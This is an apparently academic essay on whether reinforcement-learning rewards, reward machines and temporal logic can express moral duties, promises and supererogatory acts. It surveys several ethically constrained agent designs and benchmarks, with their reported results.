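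This is less restrictive than it sounds, because one environment can contain many situations. Suppose the start state leads to either building with equal probability, and the next state records how many children can be saved. With one child to save, the agent may do nothing or save one; with two, it may do nothing or save both. These are ordinary lists of allowed actions, so penalizing every other action meets the equal criterion. The values in the table above also meet the range criterion, since every policy that keeps to the lists has an expected reward of at least 0, and every other deterministic policy has an expected reward of at most −0.5. An ordinary Markov reward can therefore express permissions that depend on the available options, as long as the state includes the relevant facts about those options.

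This requires the designer to anticipate every morally relevant difference in what the agent can do, and the agent has to be able to observe it. If a second rescuer might arrive, or a blocked door might turn out to be open, the state has to record that too. A set of acceptable policies contains verdicts only for the environment it was written for, whereas a moral theory that compares lives and sacrifices also applies to situations nobody foresaw. If the transition probabilities change in a way the state does not record, someone has to use the theory to work out the acceptable policies again.

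## When permission depends on what was done before

An agent's past, like its options, can affect what it may do now. You may usually decline to help a friend move house, but not if you promised to help. One everyday example in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) is a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and nobody has brought it yet. A Markov reward can't depend on these events unless the state records them.

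### Making and keeping promises

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to promise a friend a favour, and later chooses whether to do it. Only promising the favour and then not doing it is forbidden. If the agent is in the same state at the second step whether or not it promised, this case has the same form as the duty to help at least once, with one forbidden policy out of four. By the balance identity, a reward that makes the three permitted policies optimal also makes breaking the promise optimal.

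Only a strange reward can meet the range criterion. Promising and then not doing the favour has to be worse than doing neither. These two policies differ only at the first step, so promising must get less reward than not promising. Every promise then lowers the total reward, even one the agent keeps, and an agent that maximises reward does the favour but never promises anything.

This problem disappears if the state at the second step includes whether the agent promised. If not doing the favour after promising has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the three permitted courses each have a value of 0 and breaking the promise has a value of −0.9.

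### Recording the first choice

We can change the two-encounter example in the same way, by splitting the second meeting into two states, one for an agent that helped the first person and one for an agent that refused. The three duties that failed the equal criterion then become lists of allowed actions.

| State | Help at least once | Treat both alike | Help exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | Help or refuse | Help or refuse | Help or refuse |
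| Second meeting, after helping | Help or refuse | Help | Refuse |
| Second meeting, after refusing | Help | Refuse | Help |

By the allowed-actions theorem, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the others now expresses each duty. Rewards of this kind can express all 15 non-empty sets of courses of action. For any set, we can allow an action whenever some acceptable course starts with what the agent has done so far and continues with that action.

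The record also solves two problems from earlier sections. One was that an official who tosses a coin for each applicant passed the equal-treatment test. With the record, treating the second applicant differently from the first carries a penalty of 1. The coin-tosser does this half the time and gets −0.45 on average, while an official who always treats them alike gets 0.

The other problem was the dependants case, where no single reward could rank helping one stranger first, helping neither second and helping both last. With a record of past acts, we can give a reward of 1 for the first act of help, whenever it comes, and −3 for the second. The values of hn, nh, nn and hh are then 1, 0.9, 0 and −1.7, and cut-offs at 0.5 and −0.5 separate the three grades correctly. A maximiser now helps exactly one person.

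A record of the past can't help when a duty connects situations that never occur in the same run. One example is the duty to be ready to help in at least one of two emergencies that can't both arise. Whichever emergency arises, the agent's history doesn't include what it would have done in the other. A record also doesn't help with the duty to hold a fair lottery for a single dose of medicine, because there is only one choice to make.

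### What the record costs

The most obvious drawback of recording past choices is that it enlarges the environment. With 20 meetings, a complete record turns 20 states into 1,048,575. Most duties need far fewer. A duty to help at least once only requires recording whether the agent has helped yet, which takes 39 states. A duty to help at least ten times requires a count that stops at ten, which takes 165. The agent may refuse as long as enough meetings remain for it to reach ten. These lists allow every permitted course of action, whereas the best menu without a record left out nearly all of the permitted policies.

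These lists also depend on a last opportunity to help. An agent that has helped nobody may refuse at any meeting but the last, so if there is no last meeting, it may refuse forever. If each meeting has a 10% chance of being the last and the agent can't tell which one is, every refusal before its first act of help carries a 10% risk of violating the duty. A strict theory would then require it to help the first person it meets, so the imperfect duty would no longer let it choose when to help.

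Waiting for the last opportunity can also make a duty harder to learn. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) warns that a reward based on a whole sequence comes as a "surprise" at the end, and suggests rewarding progress earlier. But early rewards for helping could favour helping sooner, even though the duty does not.

Someone also has to record what the agent has done. In *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), an agent sees images of a grid and has to visit certain items. The current image shows whether it is on an item, but not which ones it visited before. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove, gives an algorithm that takes a history-dependent reward and builds an equivalent environment with a Markov reward. Such methods need a full description of the environment and the reward, so *Reinforcement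 Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* develops ways for an agent to learn from experience what to record.

Deciding what to record takes moral judgement. If the state only records whether the agent has helped, holding a door open satisfies the duty to help as well as saving a life does. The designer also has to decide whether failed attempts count, and whether a promise still binds after the friend has forgotten it. When in doubt, it seems safer to record too much, because a reward doesn't have to depend on every fact in the state, but it can't depend on one that is missing. The drawback is that a complete enough record, like freely redescribing options, lets a reward express almost any pattern of conduct.

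### Why the past is normally left out

Abel and colleagues choose not to let reward depend directly on history, partly for the practical reasons given earlier and partly because of what reward means. In fields such as economics and biology, reward usually stands for the immediate worth of a state of affairs, like the cost of buying a solar panel. They add that Markov rewards can represent immediate worth if we have an appropriate way to describe states of affairs. A record of what was done before fits this view well, since breaking a promise can be bad at the moment it happens as long as the description of that moment includes the promise.

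Bowling and colleagues make the role of the past precise in their fifth condition, the one about time, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a first step, let A and B be two ways things could go afterwards, and write tA for t followed by A. In terms of utility u, the condition requires

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. Since γ(t) is never negative, the first step can't reverse the preference between A and B.

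The condition requires indifference between two gambles and doesn't refer to utilities. When γ(t) is 1, one gamble is a fair coin toss between tA and B, and the other is between tB and A. In both gambles, t, A and B each occur half the time, so the condition holds that it shouldn't matter whether t comes before A or before B. Together, the five conditions guarantee a Markov reward r with u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is how reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, except that the discount may vary.

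The duty to treat both people alike breaks the fifth condition. To see why, let A be the act of helping the second person and B the act of refusing.

- After helping the first person, A is better than B, so u(A) > u(B).
- After refusing the first person, B is better than A, so u(B) > u(A).

The two lines can't both be true. Bowling and colleagues work through an example with the same form as the duty to help exactly one person. Their explanation mentions only one of the two first steps, but the contradiction needs both, because either line alone is consistent with some positive γ(t).

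They cite *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) for a way of constructing states that resolves this example. If the state records what was done before, "helping after having helped" and "helping after having refused" are different events, so a preference may treat them differently without reversing.

A record doesn't help with the other type of counterexample, which concerns states the agent never reaches. The policies in such a counterexample produce identical histories, so their records would be the same.

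The fifth condition therefore looks more like a test of how we describe situations than a requirement on morality. An official who treats people alike isn't incoherent, and violates the condition only if the description of the second case leaves out the first. The other four conditions are harder to satisfy by adding detail. For example, a strict priority that violates continuity still violates it when the agent remembers everything.

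### Reward machines and temporal logic

A reward machine keeps a compact record of what has happened. It moves between a finite number of internal states in response to events, and the reward can depend on its current state. For the duty to help at least once, the machine needs two main states, "nobody helped yet" and "somebody helped". It moves from the first to the second when the agent helps. The agent loses 1 if it refuses at the last meeting while the machine is still in the first state.

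*Reward Machines* (2020) points out that a machine with one state can produce any Markov reward. The reward from a larger machine is Markov over the combined state of the environment and the machine, so an agent should consider both when it chooses. But a finite machine can't count without limit, so it can represent a duty to help at least ten times but not a duty never to let refusals outnumber acts of help over an unlimited number of meetings.

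Linear temporal logic describes whole courses of events with formulas built from words like "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, the duty to help at least once is written "eventually help". A formula is either true or false of a course of events, much as a course of action is either permitted or forbidden. Subramani and colleagues define the value of a policy under a formula as the probability that the formula is true when the policy is followed.

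They prove that this way of ranking policies can't strictly order three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, because each has a value of either 0 or 1. One formula can therefore separate permitted policies from forbidden ones, but can't also rank supererogatory policies above merely permitted ones. A Markov reward with two cut-offs did both in the original example.

When there is no last opportunity to help, temporal logic can produce a ranking that no reward machine or Markov reward can. Suppose an agent meets one person in need every day forever, and helps each with probability p. If p is above 0, the agent is certain to help somebody eventually, so "eventually help" gives every such policy a value of 1. If p is 0, the value is 0. Subramani and colleagues show that under a reward machine or Markov reward, a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in its value,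 so if all the policies with p above 0 tie, the policy that never helps must tie with them.

It isn't clear that a moral theory should adopt this ranking, though. An agent that helps with a chance of one in a million each day passes with the highest score, but on average it takes about 2,700 years to help anyone. For agents with finite lives, a requirement to help by a deadline seems closer to what a duty to help means.

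Abel and Ho list temporal logic as more expressive than Markov reward, but the result about three policies shows that this is wrong for a single true-or-false formula. Reward machines are more expressive than Markov reward, and they include all Markov rewards. In Subramani and colleagues' comparison, reward machines and temporal logic can each express rankings that the other can't.

### Repeated rescue

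Philosophers disagree about whether past help matters even when a life is at stake. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that we must prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything nearly as important. In his best-known case, you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, and saving the child would ruin your clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you must save the child.

Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, replies that people imagine this as a one-off event, assuming that they have not often made such sacrifices before and won't often have to again. He describes Unlucky Lisa, whose bank account loses $200 to hackers every five minutes until she reaches the bank. Her route passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child, and each rescue takes about five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

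Singer's principle would require Lisa to keep rescuing children until she had little left beyond basic necessities, and never to rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks she may stop at least once in 80 years to enjoy something less important, such as an evening at the theatre. He leaves open how many children she must save, though he is inclined to think it is a great many. Even one a day for 80 years would mean about 29,200 rescues and cost $5.84 million.

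One might object that our intuitions about such a bizarre case are unreliable. Timmerman answers that we would then have to distrust our intuitions about Singer's pond too. He accepts that his case won't persuade impartial consequentialists, since he only aims to show that common-sense morality doesn't commit people to Singer's principle. Logins (2016) criticised the argument in *Save the children!*, and Timmerman (2018) replied in *Save (some of) the Children* that one of the criticisms rests on a common misunderstanding of Singer. The case seems to show that agreeing about one rescue doesn't settle the question of repeated rescue. Pummer's judgement that a large enough sacrifice makes refusal permissible supports the same conclusion, if many small sacrifices can add up to a large one.

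A duty to rescue every time requires no record of past choices, because refusing is always forbidden. A duty to do enough over a lifetime can take at least two forms, which require different records. Under one, Lisa must rescue children until her total sacrifice reaches a limit, and may then stop. This requires only a running total, and it works even if there is no last opportunity to rescue. But if the limit were $100,000, she would reach it after 500 rescues, or about 42 hours of work, and could then let children drown every day for the rest of her life. Before then, she would also have no choice about when to help.

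On the other form, Lisa must make a certain number of rescues in her lifetime but may choose when. She can go to the theatre tonight if she can still reach that number later. Like the duty to help at least once, this requires a count and a last opportunity, but Lisa doesn't know when she will die, so she can't tell which opportunity is her last. A designer could instead set a yearly quota, which provides regular deadlines, but then an extra rescue in December wouldn't count toward the quota that starts in January.

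Neither rule fully captures Timmerman's point, because people's judgements about the single pond also depend on what they expect to happen later. Two people with identical pasts may face different demands if one will probably never see another drowning child and the other will see hundreds tomorrow. The state therefore has to include what the agent can expect as well as what it has done.

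## Learning agents built to respect moral categories

The simplest way to use a set of acceptable policies is to give an agent an ordinary task, such as making a delivery, and let it choose only from that set. The reward measures how well the agent does its task, and the moral theory determines which policies it may use. Some designers instead build the moral theory into the reward, or have the agent infer its obligations from rules.

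### Accepting or rejecting whole policies

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, took the first approach. Their system takes in a model of the task and a "moral principle", a function that accepts or rejects each policy. The agent follows whichever accepted policy does the task best. They wrote three principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

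- Divine command theory: the agent may never take an action that could lead to a forbidden state.
- Prima facie duties: each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance.
- Virtue ethics: in every state, the agent must do what some moral exemplar did there.

The first and third principles amount to lists of allowed actions, so a reward could express them under the equal criterion. The second is a single reward with a cut-off. In general, a principle can be any function of the policy, but for these three, linear programming can find the best accepted policy.

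The test simulated a car crossing a city. Pedestrian traffic was heavy 20% of the time and light otherwise. On each road, the car could drive at the speed limit, 10 mph above it or 10 mph below it. Svegliato and colleagues measured the "price of morality", the task value the car loses by obeying the principle. The table gives the range over three trips.

| Principle | Version | Loss of task value |
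|---|---|---|
| Divine command | No speeding | 14.55% to 20.12% |
| Divine command | No speeding, and slow down in heavy traffic | 21.13% to 27.92% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 3 | 16.07% to 24.30% |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance of 9 | 7.15% to 18.87% |
| Virtue ethics | Cautious exemplars | 21.13% to 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics | Exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 30.28% to 94.43% |

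Two rows are identical because the cautious exemplars drive just as a hurried driver would under the stricter divine commands. The last row doesn't fit the published definition, under which adding exemplars can only expand the car's set of permitted actions. The loss could rise only if the test required the car both to be cautious and to avoid those places.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to write the same requirements both by editing the reward and by setting up prima facie duties. The car could break certain speed rules at most once on average, and could never speed in heavy traffic. With duties, every expert produced the best policy within the rules, in 24 minutes on average. Reward editing took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies broke the rules too often or were needlessly slow. The comparison may be unfair to reward editing, because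 a limit on average violations can call for a policy that randomises, and no reward function can make such a policy the only optimal one.

A follow-up by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, added principles based on act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and John Rawls's veil of ignorance. These principles require a model of the other people the agent's actions affect. Under the veil principle, for example, the agent's prospects must stay close to those of other people whose situations match its own when the facts hidden by the veil are ignored. The time needed to compute such constraints can grow exponentially with the number of people.

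All these principles classify policies as either acceptable or unacceptable, and the agent then chooses the acceptable policy that best serves its task. Suppose the principle in the two-encounter example is to help at least once, and each act of help delays the agent's task equally. The agent will follow nh, helping only the second person, because discounting gives less weight to the later delay. The principle allows it to help both people, but it will do so only if helping happens to suit its task.

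### A bonus for praiseworthy acts

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, set out to include supererogatory acts. They describe a moral value, such as civility, with a set of norms that forbid, permit or require acts and a score from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy each act is. The agent gets −1 whenever it breaks a norm and a bonus equal to the score of any praiseworthy act it performs. Permitted acts that are neutral or somewhat bad get 0. The designer multiplies this ethical reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for the agent's own task.

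In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which breaks a norm if it hits another agent, or take it to a bin, which is praiseworthy but slower. Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight:

| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal when the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
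| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

An agent following the regimented policy never hits anyone but otherwise puts its task first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the ethical policy, so they choose a weight just above 7. They prove that a large enough weight exists in any finite environment where some policy breaks no norm and earns the largest possible bonus. An agent trained by Q-learning settled on the ethical policy within 1,500 episodes.

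Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' norms permit throwing the rubbish aside when nobody gets hurt, so taking it to the bin is supererogatory in the sense used here. But they define ethical behaviour as keeping every norm and acting as praiseworthily as possible, so taking it to the bin becomes the only ethical choice. Knoks and Slavkovik's rule that the right policy is the one with the highest moral reward has the same drawback. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive, but argue that their guarantees require it. The agent can choose between the regimented and ethical policies only at a weight of exactly 7, where both total 2.27.

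Using one weight for both parts makes the problem worse, because a designer who raises it to make compliance more certain also makes the praiseworthy act compulsory. Separate weights would avoid this. Among these three policies, a weight above 6.48 on the norms rules out the unethical one without any bonus, and the agent then prefers the regimented policy if the weight on the bonus is below 7. The designer could therefore choose which policy the agent follows, but the agent would still have no choice.

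Adding the penalty and the bonus can also lead the agent to do wrong, because good deeds can offset bad ones. The theorem's condition excludes such cases. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Stojanovski and colleagues that deals with this problem by giving strict priority to avoiding harm and only then maximising good. Because the agent must still maximise good, it has no choice about harmless good acts.

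### Moral goals and moral constraints

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built an agent that infers its obligations from reasons and compared it with one built with Rodriguez-Soto's method. In a simulation, a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and a collision with the robot on the bridge can also push someone in.

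The reason-based robot uses rules that connect a fact to an obligation. For example, if someone is in the water, it should rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it should not push them off. When two obligations conflict, the robot follows the rule with higher priority, or picks at random if neither has priority. It learns the rules and priorities from a "moral judge", which responds to a wrong act by naming the obligation and the reason for it. A human could be the judge, but Dargasz used a program, which taught the robot to prioritize rescuing people over not pushing anyone off the bridge.

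The obligation not to push people is a moral constraint, so a filter removes any action likely to break it, and the robot chooses the remaining action that is best for its delivery. The obligation to rescue people is a moral goal, so a separately trained neural network takes control and selects one action in each state until everyone is out of the water.

Unlike constraints, goals leave the robot no latitude. Dargasz discusses people who are stuck in the water but will never drown, so the robot must rescue them eventually, but it is never too late to do so. If the robot treats the rescue as a moral goal, it sets off at once and loses its choice about when to help.

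Dargasz ran each robot 1,000 times:

| Result | Reason-based robot | Robot with a bonus for rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs in which someone fell or was pushed in | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

All 44 pushes happened when the robot's obligations conflicted, so it was following the priority it had learned. The other robot avoided pushing by waiting a moment for the bridge to clear, since it had learned that it would still arrive in time. Dargasz trained this second robot with an ethical weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 that Rodriguez-Soto's method required across all states.

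The robots also differed in how they handled rescues. The robot with the bonus learned where a person on the shore would fall in, and went there to wait before delivering its package. The reason-based robot had no obligation until someone was in the water, and it often finished its delivery first. Standing guard seems supererogatory, but neither robot treated it as optional, because one had an incentive to do it and the other had no reason to. The bonus is also an odd measure of goodness, because it depends on someone falling in, so the robot would gain nothing by warning that person away from the edge.

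The reason-based robot also doesn't weigh probabilities. In another test, Dargasz started every run with a conflict, and each collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water. When people in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone into the water in 456 of 1,000 runs and completed the rescue in 761. At 30%, it still pushed someone in during 450 runs but completed the rescue in only 413. Dargasz argues that the priority is still reasonable if the judge doesn't know these probabilities. A judge who did know them might well reverse it.

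Filters also have to be in place while the robot learns its task. In a version with two bridges, a person permanently blocked one. A robot trained without the filter kept trying to use the blocked bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. After training with the filter, it took the other bridge and delivered every package without pushing anyone.

### Scoring agents against ranked norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 98 problems modelled on trolley cases such as the footbridge case. It judges an agent by a "Morality Chain", a list of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm prescribes or prohibits something rather than simply permitting it.

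A policy gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average. In one problem, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes that person onto the track. With two norms, the higher one has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The overall scores are then:

| Choice | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm comes first | Minimising deaths comes first |
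|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The benchmark has no cut-offs, so these scores don't show which choices are wrong. In the first ordering, adding cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.996 would make pushing forbidden, doing nothing merely permitted and pulling the lever supererogatory. But the scores alone would not justify those values.

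Some problems involve self-sacrifice, like Urmson's case of the soldier and the grenade. Two of the four chains that Rosen and colleagues tested include a norm against harm to the agent itself because, in their view, morality permits, or sometimes requires, people to favour themselves. But both chains rank harm to humans above harm to the agent, so an agent that declines to sacrifice itself for a person gets a lower score. Reversing the order would instead lower its score for making the sacrifice, so a strict ranking of norms can't represent both choices as permissible.

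Rosen and colleagues trained agents in 14 combinations of chain and problem. The task reward was 100 for reaching a goal, −1 for each step and −100 if the agent came to harm. Some agents also received a moral penalty for breaking norms.

| Training method | Use of the moral cost | Range of scores | Combinations where it beat random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard algorithm | None | 0.019 to 0.520 | 2 of 14 |
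| PPO-Lagrangian | A limit, with an adjustable penalty | 0.019 to 0.764 | 1 of 14 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | A limit that restricts each update | 0.470 to 0.906 | 12 of 14 |
| Shaped PPO | Subtracted from the task reward | 0.786 to 0.996 | 14 of 14 |

Standard PPO tended to protect the agent and did badly at minimising harm to humans, as expected given its reward. The best method in every combination was the simplest way of adding morality, a penalty inside the reward. But a high score can be a sign of inaction. Choosing random actions scored as high as 0.955 in one combination, probably because a random agent seldom pushes anyone and that combination gives nearly all the weight to avoiding personal harm.

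The moral penalty is not a Markov reward unless the state records earlier violations. A norm against pushing penalizes an agent only for its first push in each episode, so it gives the agent no reason to avoid a second. A separate norm about the number of people harmed may still penalize the second push.

### Planning under conflicting theories

Kolker's planner is for designers who want to take several moral theories into account. It draws on the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, in which one judges a decision by imagining looking back on it from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to some theory, another policy could have led to a better outcome and was the better choice beforehand. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the probability of such outcomes, with each objection counted separately. The acceptable policies are those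 with the lowest non-acceptability.

In Kolker and colleagues' test case, Hal has lost his insulin and may die before his next delivery. He can wait at home, or steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may then die herself. The planner is given one theory that counts only Hal's welfare and another that counts only Carla's. If they have equal priority, Hal should steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. If Carla's welfare has strict priority, he should wait. Adding an absolute rule against stealing, with the same priority as the other two theories, raises the non-acceptability to 0.237, but Hal should still steal. The increase of 0.128 matches the chance that he survives two ten-minute steps without being caught, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, which suggests that the rule penalises only successful theft. A rule that allows theft with compensation gives a lower figure, 0.147.

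The planner therefore finds the least objectionable option even when every option is objectionable, whereas Svegliato's method returns nothing if no policy satisfies the principle. The planner's drawback is that it can require the best policy. If the only theory in the two-encounter example counts acts of help, hh is the only acceptable policy, because anyone who followed another could look back and see that more help was possible.

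Kolker and colleagues limit how much an agent must sacrifice by setting a budget for the expected cost of a policy. They worry that an agent managing a company's investments might otherwise give to charity until the company went bankrupt. Suppose that an agent has two chances to help, each act of help costs 1, each refusal costs 0.1 and the budget is 1.5. The planner rules out helping twice (hh), which costs 2. Never helping (nn) is within the budget but is worse than helping once (hn or nh), which costs 1.1, so the agent must help exactly once. Under a limited duty of beneficence, a second act of help would be supererogatory, but here the budget rules it out.

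The test case had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner took less than a tenth of a second. Kolker and colleagues expect the required computation to grow exponentially, and they recommend the planner for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Checking obligations with deontic logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to work out which obligations an agent's reward gives it. They define an agent as obligated to bring something about if every optimal policy guarantees it. A designer can then check whether these obligations include the ones the agent ought to have.

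One example is a drone that carries hazardous material to a hospital. It gets 10 points at the hospital and −1 everywhere else, so its optimal policy takes the shortest route. The designer also wants it to avoid a playground with a probability of at least, say, 75%. The requirement is a probability because the drone slips in an unintended direction 30% of the time. One algorithm, which can handle environments with tens of thousands of states, finds the optimal policy and checks whether it meets the requirement. If it doesn't, a second algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the drone's actions until the policy meets the requirement, while trying to keep the reward high.

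The definition of obligation closely resembles the equal criterion. With the earlier reward for the duty to help the second person, hh and nh are both optimal, so helping that person is obligatory and helping the first is optional. Like the equal criterion, the logic can't represent one permitted policy as better than another.

The algorithm can also mistake optional acts for obligations, because it assumes there is only one optimal policy and picks one when several tie. If it picks hh here, it will report that the agent is also obligated to help the first person. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that checking every optimal policy would correct this mistake.

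### Which agents can decline

The table compares the systems on the three moral grades and on whether an agent can leave a supererogatory act undone.

| System | Moral input | Grades | Can the agent decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svegliato and colleagues | A principle that accepts or rejects policies | Two | Yes, and it will if the act interferes with its task |
| Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues | Norms and scores for praiseworthy acts | Three for acts, two for policies | Not at the weight they recommend |
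| Dargasz | Reasons, obligations and priorities | Two | Yes, it pursues its task unless it has an obligation |
| Rosen and colleagues | Ranked prescriptions and prohibitions | A score without cut-offs | Only by accepting a lower score |
| Kolker and colleagues | Moral theories, priorities and a budget | Two | Only if no theory counts the good the act would do |
| Shea-Blymyer and Abbas | A reward and required probabilities | Two | Only if declining is also optimal |

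Only Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give supererogatory acts their own category, and their agent has to perform them. Svegliato's and Dargasz's agents can decline such acts, but nothing in their models distinguishes declining a good act from choosing between two equally good ones.

These two designs could be combined. The norms would determine which policies the agent may follow, and the scores for praiseworthy acts would rank those policies without entering the reward the agent maximises. In the rubbish example, the agent could offer two permitted policies, one with a task value of 1.43 and a praise value of 0.12, and the other with 0.59 and 0.24. Whoever sent the agent could decide whether the more civil policy is worth the delay.
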